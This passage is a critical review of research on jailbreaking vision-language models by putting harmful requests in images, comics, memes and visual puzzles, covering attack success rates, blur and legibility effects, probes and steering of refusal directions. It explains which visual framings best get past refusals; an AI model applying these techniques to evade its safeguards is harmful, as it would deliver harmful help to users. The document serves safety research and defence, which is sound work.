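A model may be able to comply with a harmful request after guessing its gist, but may need to read more of the text to refuse it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports refusal rates for ten models given a harmless question with a harmful image. Nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time when the image showed a harmful scene. Refusal rates were 10% to 60% for images containing harmful writing, and seemed to rise with the amount of harmful text a model could read. Making text easier to read can therefore increase refusals as well as compliance. If a model needs less of the text to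 infer the request than to recognise the wording it learnt to refuse, ASR would peak at intermediate legibility, even without overload. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

### Why blur lowered attack success in one study and raised it in the other

The two teams' results for blur point in opposite directions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that heavy blur lowered ASR on all four of their models. Song and colleagues found that blurring clear images raised it from 3.5% to 46.9% on Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% on Qwen3-VL. Their other distortions, such as noise and covering parts of the text, raised it much less, to between 9.5% and 17.8%. (The starting figure of 8.1% is hard to square with the 35.1% that they give elsewhere for clear images on Qwen3-VL. Measured from 35.1%, blur would still nearly double ASR.)

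The simplest explanation for the different results is that the teams blurred the text by different amounts. Balakrishnan and colleagues used two strengths of blur. Relative to the height of the letters, the moderate one is weaker than any that Song and colleagues tried, while the heavy one falls within Song and colleagues' range. Balakrishnan and colleagues could have missed a narrow peak between their two strengths, in which case both teams' results could fit the same curve.

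Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model that both teams tested, doesn't fit this explanation well. Its images had small letters but no blur. Song and colleagues measured its peak ASR, 42.9%, at a resolution where the letters were about as tall in pixels as the second-smallest size tested by Balakrishnan and colleagues. But at that size, Balakrishnan and colleagues measured an ASR of 10.5%, lower than for larger letters.

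The difference in prompts is the most likely reason. When the prompts were typed as text, Claude complied with 46.6% of those that Balakrishnan and colleagues used and none of those that Song and colleagues used. A model may have learnt to recognise a well-known role-play framing and refuse any request inside it. Faint lettering could then hide the framing and let the request through, but it would not help in this way with prompts that Claude does not recognise. The much smaller peak without role-play fits this explanation, though those figures cover only Doubao and Qwen3-VL. Wording does matter on other models. At one readable letter size, GPT-4o's ASR ranged from 0% to 38.4% depending on the type of text jailbreak, compared with 0.3% to 7.7% across all twelve sizes.

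The blur tests also used different versions of Qwen3-VL. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran one with 4 billion parameters, while Song and colleagues apparently ran the one with 235 billion, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A larger model may be able to read blurred text that a small one can't.

Differences in judging probably explain less. Song and colleagues used three language models as judges, with human experts deciding the 4.1% of replies on which the models disagreed, and required specific harmful content. The other study's single GPT-4o judge was more lenient. Leniency should raise ASR in every condition, so it's hard to see how it would turn a rise into a fall. Chen and colleagues found that two judges could differ by up to 18 percentage points on the same condition, but the blur effects on Doubao and Qwen3-VL are more than twice that size.

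Of these explanations, only the role-play framing has direct experimental support, and that support is partial. A decisive test would need only one team's images, the other team's models and a single judge for both.

### Which property of the image makes the difference

Chen and colleagues took four published types of image jailbreak, whose images differ in many ways at once, and tried to find out which of those differences affects attack success rate (ASR). They tested 313 harmful requests on five main models, kept the typed instruction identical throughout, and measured each image's properties before showing it to a model. They attributed a change in ASR to one property only when no other measured property had changed.

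Only one result held under that rule. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the ASR was 11.9 points higher when the pictures surrounding the harmful text were related to the request than when they were made for a different request. The difference was 8.9 points when the swapped pictures came from the same category of harm. The other models showed no clear effect. A picture's relation to a request can matter only if the model recognises what the picture shows, so this result concerns picture recognition, which the lettering experiments do not test.

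Two flawed comparisons by Chen and colleagues seemed to show that attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply with the number of panels in an image. In one, ASR on the small open model Gemma-3-4B rose from 2.9% to 45.7%. When they checked the images, they found that the harmful text appeared only in the versions with the most panels, so the increase mostly reflected whether the text was present. They then kept the text in every image and varied the number of different pictures around it, and ASR on Gemma stayed at about 46%.

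Shrinking the harmful text while keeping it legible raised ASR on Gemma by 7 points in a single run, which would have been statistically significant on a standard test. Averaged over three runs per request, the rise was 1.2 points, well within chance. The small peak in Claude's figures across letter sizes may also be due to chance. On GLM-4.1V-Thinking, shrinking the text seemed to lower ASR from 73.5% to 50.2%, although the paper also reports a small rise for the same comparison.

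Chen and colleagues report a further result that the overload explanation does not account for. They left the harmful text sharp and blurred only the unrelated photographs around it, and ASR on Gemma rose from 40.9% to 55.3%. Scrambling the photographs raised it to 60.7%. The text was no harder to read, so the effort of deciphering it cannot explain these increases. Sharp photographs may compete with the text for the model's attention, but Chen and colleagues leave the reason open.

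### Enough to act on

These experiments are strong evidence that image understanding is necessary for the attacks to work. When the writing disappears or becomes unreadable, ASR falls to nearly zero on most models. Mistral and Qwen3-VL-4B still had ASRs of 15.0% and 23.9% on images with the smallest letters, either because they could read some of them or because a lenient judge counted vague replies as harmful. The attacks need only modest reading ability, since Doubao's ASR peaked when it read only 69% of the words correctly.

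The evidence for the causal claim is weaker. When the writing in an image is hard to read, making it easier to read raises the attack success rate (ASR). Once a model can read most of a request, however, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no further rise, and Song and colleagues found a fall. Neither result supports the idea that a model that reads clear text perfectly is at greater risk from it than one that reads it fairly well.

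However, both teams changed the image rather than the model, and all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Applying their results to better models assumes that improving a model's image understanding has the same effect as making the image clearer. If it does, the effect on safety depends on how well the older model could read the image. An image it could not read at all may become readable with difficulty to its successor, and more dangerous, while one it could already read with difficulty may become clear, and safer.

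An attacker can choose how faint to make the writing, so the peak ASR matters more than the ASR on any fixed set of images. Better reading might lower the peak, or it might only move it to fainter images. Results from Song and colleagues hint at the second possibility. The two models whose ASR peaked at the coarsest resolution, both versions of Qwen3-VL, could still transcribe more than 96% of the characters at that resolution. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also read very well, and its ASR peaked at a much finer resolution and rose by only ten points.

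## Experiments that put the same request in words and in pictures

Changing how legible an image is cannot show whether the model would have refused the same request as typed text. To find out, researchers put one request to a model twice, once typed and once as an image, and compare the attack success rates (ASRs). The difference is the text-image safety gap:

gap = ASR_image − ASR_text = (u_image × c_image) − (u_text × c_text)

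The conditional attack success rate, c, is the share of understood requests that the model complies with. Models understand nearly every typed request, so ASR_text is close to c_text, while c_image is at least as high as ASR_image. If ASR_image is higher than ASR_text, then the model complied with a larger share of the requests it understood when they came as images, so its refusals did not fully carry over from text. Poor vision cannot produce this result, because it only lowers ASR_image.

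A negative gap is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused more of the images or simply understood fewer of them.

Neither result shows whether better vision would widen the gap, since both rates come from one model with one level of vision.

The design also depends on the two requests being the same. Turning a request into a picture often means rewording it, putting it in a story or allowing more attempts, and each of these can raise ASR even without a picture.

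### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025; first preprint 2023) tested typographic images on six open VLMs. The researchers tried each of 500 harmful questions five times, checked the replies by hand, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The average attack success rate was 82.5% for the images and 44.8% for the typed questions.

Part of that gap arose because one of the six models, CogVLM, misunderstood the typed questions. It answered them by saying that the image contained no information, and Gong and colleagues counted those replies as safe. Its ASR was 8.2% on typed questions and 87.0% on images. Without CogVLM, the average gap shrinks from 37.7 points to 29.5.

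FigStep also changes the wording of the request. Gong and colleagues ran further tests with 50 of the questions on three models to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of presenting the request as an image.

| Model | Original question, typed | Original question, as image | FigStep wording, typed | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32% | 0% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 18% | 26% | 30% | 90% |
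| CogVLM | 10% | 4% | 0% | 82% |

Moving the original question into an image raised ASR slightly on MiniGPT-4 and lowered it on the other two models. The image made a large difference only when combined with the new wording. Gong and colleagues think a direct question triggers refusals more easily, even inside an image. LLaVA may also have scored zero because it didn't understand the question, since it had trouble transcribing such images.

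FigStep has since become less effective. When Azulay and colleagues tried it on six recent models, again with up to five attempts per request, ASR averaged about 22%. It ranged from 3.8% on GPT-5.2 to 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close behind at 45.9%. The requests and the judging differed from those in the original study, so the 22% is only roughly comparable with the original 82.5%.

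### Moving the whole instruction into an image

The more recent *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) kept the instruction the same and changed only its form. It tested three open models on 13 categories of requests from MM-SafetyBench. The benchmark has one fully typed version of each request and three in which a picture conveys the key phrase. The paper compared each of these four versions with one in which the whole instruction appeared as an image, making 156 comparisons across the models and categories.

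ASR rose in 126 of them, and the average change was 6.99 percentage points. The average change was 3.74 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 7.93 for InternVL3-38B and 9.30 for LLaVA-1.6-34B.

Only 39 of the comparisons were between an image and text alone, because the other three versions already included a picture. The average rise in those 39 was larger, at 11.60 points. It was 8.4 points for Qwen, 12.4 for InternVL and 13.9 for LLaVA, based on the published figures for each category.

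Much of this rise came from milder requests, where it is often debatable whether answering does any harm. In the four categories that cover legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions, the image raised ASR by an average of 19.7 points over typed text, compared with 8.0 points in the other nine categories. For requests about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 0% with text to 1% with the image on Qwen and from 4% to 10% on LLaVA, and stayed at 0% on InternVL.

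Differences in reading ability probably don't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues had smaller models from the same three families transcribe ordinary passages from images, and the transcriptions were nearly perfect. If the larger models read the harmful instructions as accurately, u was close to 1 for both text and images, and the gap came from how often the models complied.

VLMs may give more weight to writing in a picture than to typed text, but this cannot fully explain the safety gap. In the main part of their study, Lee and colleagues gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learnt in training. On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 accepted the contradicting claim more readily from an image than from typed text. But LLaVA-1.6-34B, which had the largest safety gap of the three models in the jailbreak test, accepted it more readily from typed text.

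Some of the other results raise doubts about the scoring. Qwen's ASR on illegal activity was 77% when a generated scene replaced the key phrase and 3% when the phrase appeared as legible words. A scene usually conveys a phrase less precisely than words do, so the judge may have counted some harmless answers to misunderstood requests as harmful. This problem should affect the comparison with typed text less, because the models could read the instruction in both forms.

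### Pictures that a model has to work out

Azulay and colleagues used pictures that demanded more of the models' vision. These conveyed harmful requests in four ways: a code of symbols, an object that the model must infer from a scene, a word that it must infer from the surroundings, and visual analogies. The code mainly tests whether a model can read and match symbols. Inferring the object or word requires the model to recognise the context, and the analogies require abstract reasoning.

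Each kind of picture had a text counterpart, though hidden objects and hidden words shared one. The table shows the attack success rate for the text version first, then for the picture version. An attack counts as successful if any of several attempts succeeds.

| Model | Code | Hidden object | Hidden word | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
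| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | no text figure → 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |

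The picture version of the request worked better than the text version in 11 of the 23 comparisons and worse in 12. Some of the picture's advantages were large, such as 30 points with the code on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 points with hidden objects and 30 with hidden words on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These gaps are good evidence that a model's refusals can fail to carry over from text to pictures. But which version works better depends on the puzzle as well as the model. On Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the picture did better by 8 points with the code and worse by 26 with hidden words.

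In a summary for general readers, Azulay and colleagues say that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the text version of the code 89% of the time. That figure is the share of requests on which no attempt succeeded, so it may also include requests that the model misunderstood or only partly helped with.

The text versions also match the image versions only roughly. Working out a word from a sentence may be easier or harder than identifying an object in a photograph, and a difference in difficulty changes u. The gap then reflects how hard each puzzle is as well as how readily the model complies.

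### Why visual analogies did worse

Visual analogies succeeded less often than textual ones on all five models with results for both. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to the visual puzzles being more abstract and ambiguous, which led the models to misunderstand them more often.

This supports the claim that image understanding is necessary for such attacks. If GPT-5.2 complied equally often with the visual and textual analogies it solved, its two ASRs imply that it solved the visual ones only 54% as often as the textual ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure would be 35%. Gaps that large are plausible for difficult puzzles. But the models could also have refused a larger share of the visual analogies they solved, and the published ASRs do not rule this out.

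Azulay and colleagues suggest that some attacks may have failed because the models reasoned poorly about pictures, and that the same attacks could become more effective as models improve. This is close to claiming that stronger image understanding itself makes models easier to jailbreak, but they did not test it.

Ambiguity is also a weak basis for such a forecast, because it can come from the drawing rather than the model. If a picture fits several answers equally well, even a model with perfect vision has to guess. A better test would be to give several models harmless analogies of the same kind, then check whether the models that solve more of them also give more harmful help.

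### The same story in words and as a comic

A picture can also change the framing of a request. Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, placed 200 harmful requests in short comic strips and tested 20 models. Each request appeared in up to five comics and counted as a success if any of them worked. On this measure, the attack success rate was at least 90% on all three Gemini models, 39.0% on GPT-5.1 and 31.5% on GPT-5. As plain text, the same requests succeeded 14.5% to 29.0% of the time on the Gemini models, 6.5% on GPT-5.1 and 4.5% on GPT-5.

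When Tan and colleagues instead wrote the requests over unrelated images, without a story, average ASR across the 20 models fell from about 11% for plain text to between 5% and 6%. On 16 of the models, all three images they used gave a lower ASR than plain text. Balakrishnan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also found lower rates for text in images than for typed text on some or all of their models, so the rise Lee and colleagues measured is not general.

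Tan and colleagues tested whether the comics succeeded because of the drawings or the story by giving three small open models the same stories as text. They also tried the reworded requests without any story.

| Model | Plain request | Reworded request, any version | Story in text, any version | Comic, any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.5% | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.0% | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
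| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.0% | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

On Qwen, the comics did 85 points better than the plain requests, but the drawings account for only 2.5 of those points. Telling the story in text accounts for 73, and rewording and extra attempts account for the other 9.5. On Gemma, the comics did 7 points worse than the text version of the story. The drawings made a substantial difference only on Llama, where they added 20.5 points.

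Differences of a few points may also come from judging errors. Tan and colleagues used the majority vote of three automatic judges, and had people label a sample of the replies. On harmful requests, the automatic judges missed 18% of the replies that people considered harmful and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

The models did not need to follow much of the drawn story either. When Tan and colleagues removed the first or second panel, the attack success rate changed by at most 6 points on any of the three models. The last panel contained the request in writing, so the attack seems to have depended mainly on the models' ability to read that text.

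Tan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the weakness to the story and, on some models, part of it to the comic. They acknowledge that their text version does not separate the effect of the story from the effects of role-play and of asking a model to complete something. All three models in this test were small, so the drawings could play either a larger or a smaller part in the comics' high success rates on Gemini.

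### Adding a meme to a typed request

*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presents a meme benchmark in which the harmful instruction is always typed and the only change is whether a real internet meme accompanies it. The result shows how adding a picture affects refusals, but not whether models that refuse a typed request would also refuse it inside a picture.

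Adding the meme raised the share of harmful replies in all 14 open models, by an average of 22 percentage points. However, a reply could count as harmful without carrying out the instruction. With memes, 70% of the replies from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were harmful, but only 17% of its replies completed the task.

The team also tested other kinds of images on five of the models, using 514 instructions, to see whether memes had a distinct effect. The average share of harmful replies was 32% without an image, 48% with a typographic image, 51% with a generated scene, 54% with a scene and text together, and 59% with a meme. However, the team had written each instruction to fit its meme and drew the other images at random from a matching category of harm. Memes may therefore have produced more harmful replies because they were more closely related to the instructions.

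The random images raised the share of harmful replies by 17 to 23 percentage points, even though they had been made for other requests. The experiment didn't include a blank image for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from what the images showed. In *MMJailBench*, blank and unrelated pictures hardly raised the attack success rate, which suggests that the content matters, but that benchmark used different models.

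Asking a model to describe the meme before giving it the instruction in the next turn lowered the share of harmful replies on 13 of the 14 models. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share fell from 70% to 44%. That would fit the rival view, since describing the meme puts its content into words, the form in which the model learnt to refuse. But the extra turn also separates the instruction from the picture, and the team did not test whether an unrelated first question would have the same effect. Even after describing the meme, every model gave more harmful replies than it did without the meme.

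The benchmark also includes models of several sizes from the same families. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the effect of adding a meme fell from 40 points in the smallest model to 33 in the middle one and 7 in the largest. Within InternVL2.5, it rose and fell without a clear trend, and was 9 points in the largest model. If larger models understand pictures better, these results don't suggest that better understanding increases the effect of a meme. But larger models may also have learnt to refuse more reliably, as the largest Qwen model gave harmful replies to only 2% of the instructions when no meme was added.

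## What happens inside the model when an image carries a harmful request

When a model refuses a typed request but helps with the same request in an image, its replies don't show whether it understood the request but missed the harm, or noticed the harm and helped anyway. Better image understanding could help models notice harm they now miss, as the rival view predicts, but better vision alone would not make them safer if they already notice the harm and help anyway. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by looking inside the models.

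### Probes, shifts and steering

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers usually study the vector for the last token, which can draw on everything before it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. For an activation h, a typical probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

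where p is the estimated probability that the input is harmful, w and b are fitted to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new examples, the layer contains information that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. The model may not use that information when it decides whether to refuse, however, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies harm, such as the style of one dataset.

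A representation shift is the difference between a model's activations under two conditions, such as the same request with and without a picture, usually averaged over many inputs. Like a probe, a shift can only show a correlation with the model's behaviour. To test for a cause, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to the activations or removing one while the model runs, and check whether the reply changes.

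### Harm that registers late

Song and colleagues found that attack success rate (ASR) peaks for text that is hard but possible to read, and they used probes to look for the reason. They trained one probe per layer on typed text alone, using 120 harmful and 120 harmless examples and holding back a fifth for testing. They then applied the probes to images of harmful text. On clear images, the probes detected harm in the early layers. On the coarse images that produced the peak, early activations looked much like those for harmless inputs, and the probes detected harm only in deeper layers.

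The result for clear images favours the rival view, because probes trained only on typed text also worked on text in images. The model apparently represents harm in a similar way in both. The result for coarse images suggests that the model eventually represents the harm in those too.

Song and colleagues interpret the delay as cognitive overload, in which reading the text takes up so much of the early layers' capacity that the model detects the harmful content too late to refuse. The probes measured only the delay. A simpler explanation is that a model must recognize the words before it can detect that a sentence is harmful, and faint words take more layers to recognize. That would produce the same delay without any competition for capacity. The team also did not test whether the late signal is what prevents refusals, which they could have done by adding the harm signal to the early layers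 and checking whether refusals returned.

It is also unclear what the probes measured. In the paper's formal definition, the activation comes from the last token of the model's response, not the request. If the experiments followed that definition, the probes may partly have detected whether the model had just refused or helped, and the delay could be a result of the jailbreak rather than its cause.

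### Noticing the harm and helping anyway

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* argues that models detect the harm but fail to refuse. Earlier researchers had proposed that an image stops the model from detecting harm. They had mostly paired harmless text with a harmful image, so a model could have failed to detect the harm because the image was ambiguous. The newer study added images to openly harmful text requests.

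On three open models, probes in the middle and deep layers separated harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly. If the models had mistaken the jailbreaks for harmless requests, those two groups should have looked alike. But the harmless inputs came from a collection of ordinary questions about photographs and the harmful ones came from jailbreak benchmarks, so the probes may have picked up differences between the sources as well as differences in harmfulness.

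The study's other evidence is that many of the harmful replies contained safety warnings. It detected these by searching for phrases such as "it is essential to" and "please note that", which could appear in instructions for almost anything. The warnings are therefore weaker evidence of recognition than their frequency suggests.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, tested whether models refuse fewer harmful requests that include images because they misunderstand them. They gave six models 972 harmful requests, once as text and once as text combined with an image. Refusal rates were lower with the image on all six, falling from 82% to 50% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 83% to 57% on GPT-5.4-mini, for example. On the four open models, a judge found that an average of 92% of non-refusals addressed the harmful request at least in part, so misunderstanding explains little of the drop.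 Still, answering a request shows only that a model understood what the user wanted, not that it recognized the request as harmful.

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which models internally represent what a picture shows but refuse to talk about it.

### Clearer pictures of harm

The representation-shift study also measured how far a picture moves the model towards a jailbreak. It took the average activation for refused harmful requests and the average for successful jailbreaks, and defined the jailbreak direction d as the vector of length 1 pointing from the first to the second. For a picture I and typed text T, the jailbreak-related shift is

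s = [h(I, T) − h(T)] · d

The expression in brackets is the whole change that the picture causes, and s is the part of it that points towards a jailbreak.

In one experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers added different amounts of noise to pictures related to the harmful requests. Both s and the ASR rose as the pictures became clearer, and were highest when the pictures also contained harmful keywords. In the study's main tests on the same dataset, the ASR was 77.3% with clear pictures and 84.9% with keywords added.

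This result is hard to explain on the rival view. The request was typed in full every time, so the model could understand it without the picture, and u, the share of requests it understood, should hardly have changed. The rise must have come mostly from c, the share of understood requests that the model helped with. Refusals fell, even though a clear picture of the harm could have made the request easier to recognise and refuse.

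However, noise hides everything in a picture, and the experiment did not include equally clear pictures of harmless things. The increase may therefore have come from seeing any relevant picture, harmful or not. A second experiment paired each request with five pictures, ranked by how closely they matched the text. Closer matches produced larger shifts and a higher ASR. Harm and relevance could also have opposite effects. Chen and colleagues discuss the possibility that a harmful scene unrelated to the request makes a model less likely to help, but they did not test the mechanism.

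The correlation between s and ASR also follows partly from how the jailbreak direction is defined. The direction points from refused requests to successful ones, so any condition with more jailbreaks will tend to lie further along it. Versions of the direction computed from three datasets and three kinds of image were similar, with cosines above 0.7, so it does not seem to be specific to one dataset. But the noise experiment used only LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early model that refused just 42% of the typed requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

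Attaching an image can itself change how often a model refuses, which also complicates comparisons with typed text alone. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang and colleagues found that one open model refused more often when the prompt merely said that an image was attached. This effect cannot explain the rise in the noise experiment, where every request came with an image, but it can affect the size of any shift measured against text alone.

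### Testing the cause by steering

Steering provides stronger evidence that the jailbreak direction affects whether the model refuses. When the researchers removed the picture's contribution along this direction from LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations, the attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 12.4% for pictures with keywords. When they pushed activations the other way on harmful requests that the model had refused, between 67.7% and 80.1% became jailbreaks. The researchers did not vary how well the model understood pictures, so the experiment does not show that better vision would increase the shift.

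Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether refusals learnt from text can still work when the input includes an image. They computed a refusal direction by comparing harmless typed requests with harmful typed requests that the model had refused. They gave each model 50 harmless inputs with images and pushed its activations along that direction, against it, or along an unrelated one, by the same amount each time. The first three columns of figures show how often the models then refused. The last two show how many harmful inputs were beyond the estimated refusal threshold without any push.

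| Model | Towards refusal | Opposite | Unrelated | Harmful text beyond threshold | Harmful image input beyond threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 6% | 4% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68% | 8% | 18% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 0% | 0% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 82% | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

The steering results are good evidence that these models' refusal mechanism still works when an image is present. Whether vision training also weakens it is a separate dispute. The figures for harmful inputs fit the idea that images often fail to activate this mechanism, but they are correlational. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to cross an existing boundary, but they estimated the threshold separately for text and for images, so the models share a direction across the two rather than a fixed boundary.

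*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions taken from text can work on images and video. Steering along these directions increased refusals across five models without further training. The paper also reports that an image can push a model towards refusal, whether or not the image is safe, because of how the model encodes images. A position closer to refusal therefore does not prove that the model has detected harm.

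### Images that safety training did not cover

If models can recognise harm in an image and are able to refuse, why do they so often fail to? In *Why does weak-OOD help?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on training data. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples a model was trained on. They found that three kinds of jailbreak using altered images worked best on commercial models when the alteration was moderate, and less well when it was slight or severe. Their argument runs as follows:

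1. A jailbreak needs a model that still grasps what the user wants but does not refuse.
2. A model learns to grasp intent mainly in pre-training, from an enormous and varied collection of images and text. It learns to refuse later, in safety training.
3. Pre-training includes many unusual-looking images of text. Safety training uses far fewer examples and concentrates on common attacks.
4. A moderately unusual image is therefore close to something in the pre-training data but far from anything in the safety data. The model understands it and fails to refuse.
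5. A very unusual image is far from both, so the model no longer understands it and the jailbreak fails.

Zhou and colleagues write the fourth step as two conditions. If x is the original harmful input and x′ the altered one, then

dist(x′, pre-training data) ≤ dist(x, pre-training data) + δ₁

dist(x′, safety data) ≥ dist(x, safety data) + δ₂

where δ₂ is larger than δ₁. The distance to a dataset is the distance to its most similar example, according to a fixed model that turns inputs into vectors.

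Zhou and colleagues present this as a theoretical argument that the mismatch between understanding and refusal is inevitable, but their formulas do not establish that. The formulas give the conditions an altered image must meet for the explanation to work, and the researchers report no measurements of either distance. They also assume that developers have so far included few unusual images in safety data, but developers could add more.

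The argument also assumes that refusal depends on how closely an input resembles the safety examples. If safety training instead taught a model to refuse whenever its internal measure of harmful intent passed a certain level, the model would refuse an image whose harmful intent it recognised, even if nothing like that image had appeared in the safety data. The mismatch is therefore a likely, but not inevitable, result of narrow safety training.

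The experiments support the explanation only in part. Zhou and colleagues scrambled the images in a safety benchmark and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. From the clear images to the most scrambled ones, the share of inputs the model classified as harmful when prompted fell only from 38.8% to 34.0%, while refusals fell from 84.1% to 63.1%. This looks like the predicted pattern, with refusal more fragile than recognition. But both tests also included a typed question that was already harmful, so the model could have detected the harm from the text alone. The model also refused more than twice as many of the clear inputs as it classified as harmful, so the classification test evidently did not measure whatever triggered its refusals.

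A third test used only the images and compared the key phrases the model extracted with the correct ones. Similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.24 to 0.22. Understanding therefore stayed roughly constant, but it was already poor for clear images and had little room to fall.

The team also measured activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where signs of refusal faded faster than their measure of intent as scrambling increased. They tested 100 inputs that the model had refused in their original form. Almost any change to such inputs is likely to reduce refusals, so part of the drop may come from the selection. Their measure of intent was the similarity between activations for the original and altered inputs, which reflects much besides harm. The paper is also inconsistent about where a model represents harm and refusal. Its theoretical section places harm at the last token of the whole input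 and refusal at the last token of the user's instruction, but the team measured them the other way round.

The team built an attack based on this explanation, and it worked better than nearly all the others they compared it with. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not show which images the models' safety training had covered.

Song and colleagues claim to refute explanations of this type. They plotted a model's activations in two dimensions and found that coarse but readable images mixed with clear ones, while unreadable images formed separate groups. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' first condition, since the coarse images were still familiar to the model. It is some evidence against the second, because images so close to the clear ones should not be much further from the safety data. But the two accounts are still compatible, because a two-dimensional plot can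 hide a small shift along the direction that controls refusal, and this plot did not include any safety training data.

If Zhou and colleagues are right, attacks that use unusual images will succeed more often as models get better at reading those images, as long as refusals stay tied to familiar ones.

### Bringing images closer to text

Another way to extend refusals is to make a model represent images more like text. The distance between the two representations is called the modality gap. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured this gap by comparing the distributions of image and text vectors at every layer and combining the differences into one score.

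Models with larger gaps gave harmful replies more often. The correlation was 0.71 when the gap was measured in the finished models and 0.78 when it was measured straight after pre-training. But Yang and colleagues report a sample of only five models, and in a sample that small, a correlation as strong as 0.78 would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

They therefore intervened. While training the connecting layer between the image encoder and the language model, they added a penalty for the distance between image and text vectors:

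total loss = caption loss + α × average squared distance

The caption loss rewards the model for describing pictures correctly, and α controls the strength of the penalty. The training used no safety data.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average share of harmful replies fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model alone, given only text, averaged 12.4%, so the change recovered about 15% of the safety lost by adding images. The share fell further on two other models, from 39.5% to 30.6% on ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% on MiniGPT-4. The MiniGPT-4 result covers fewer tests because the model could not follow the instructions in the others.

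On LLaVA, the share of harmful replies fell by an average of 10.8 points in the three tests with openly harmful typed requests, but by only 1.6 points in the four where the image carried the harm and the typed text was harmless. On FigStep's typographic images, it fell from 59.0% to 58.8%. Narrowing the gap seems to have stopped pictures from weakening LLaVA's refusals of typed requests, but it did little to make the model refuse requests that arrived in pictures. This limit may not apply to every model, since harmful replies to FigStep fell by 11.8 points on ShareGPT4V.

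Narrowing the gap did not improve image understanding overall. If it had, these results would count against the hypothesis. LLaVA's average over the ten published test scores fell slightly, from 47.1 to 46.5. (The paper prints averages of 49.6 and 48.5, which do not match its scores.) The score on a test of reading text in pictures fell from 58.2 to 55.6, while the score on a general test rose from 32.6 to 35.2.

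The experiment therefore shows that a model can become somewhat safer with little loss of image understanding, which weakens the idea that developers must choose between the two. It cannot show whether better understanding makes a model safer or easier to jailbreak, because the modality gap is separate from image understanding. A model can read a picture very well while representing it quite differently from text, and representing the two alike doesn't necessarily improve how well it reads the picture.

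## Models before and after training in vision or visual reasoning

Developers improve a model's vision by training it further, so the obvious way to test whether better vision makes jailbreaking easier is to compare a model with the one it was built from. Researchers have compared VLMs with the language models inside them, and visual reasoning models, which write out reasoning steps before they answer, with the ordinary VLMs they were built from. The two models in each pair share most of their development, so these comparisons avoid many of the differences between models from rival companies.

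The side effects of the extra training do not drop out. Training that improves image understanding can also wear away refusals, and either change can raise the attack success rate (ASR). With 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it, the formula ASR = u × c gives:

ASR₁ − ASR₀ = (u₁ − u₀) × c₀ + u₁ × (c₁ − c₀)

The first term is the rise from understanding more of the harmful inputs, and the second is the rise from complying with a larger share of what the model understands. Suppose training raises u from 50% to 90% and c from 30% to 50%. ASR then rises 30 points, from 15% to 45%, but only 12 of those points come from understanding more inputs. The other 18 may come from weaker refusals, or from an effect of better understanding on compliance. Readers cannot separate these contributions if a study reports only the two ASRs.

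Typed requests can partly show whether better vision explains a rise in ASR. A model understands nearly all of them before and after training, so if ASR rises on them too, the training has weakened refusals in a way that better vision cannot explain.

### Forgetting or seeing: a dispute from 2024

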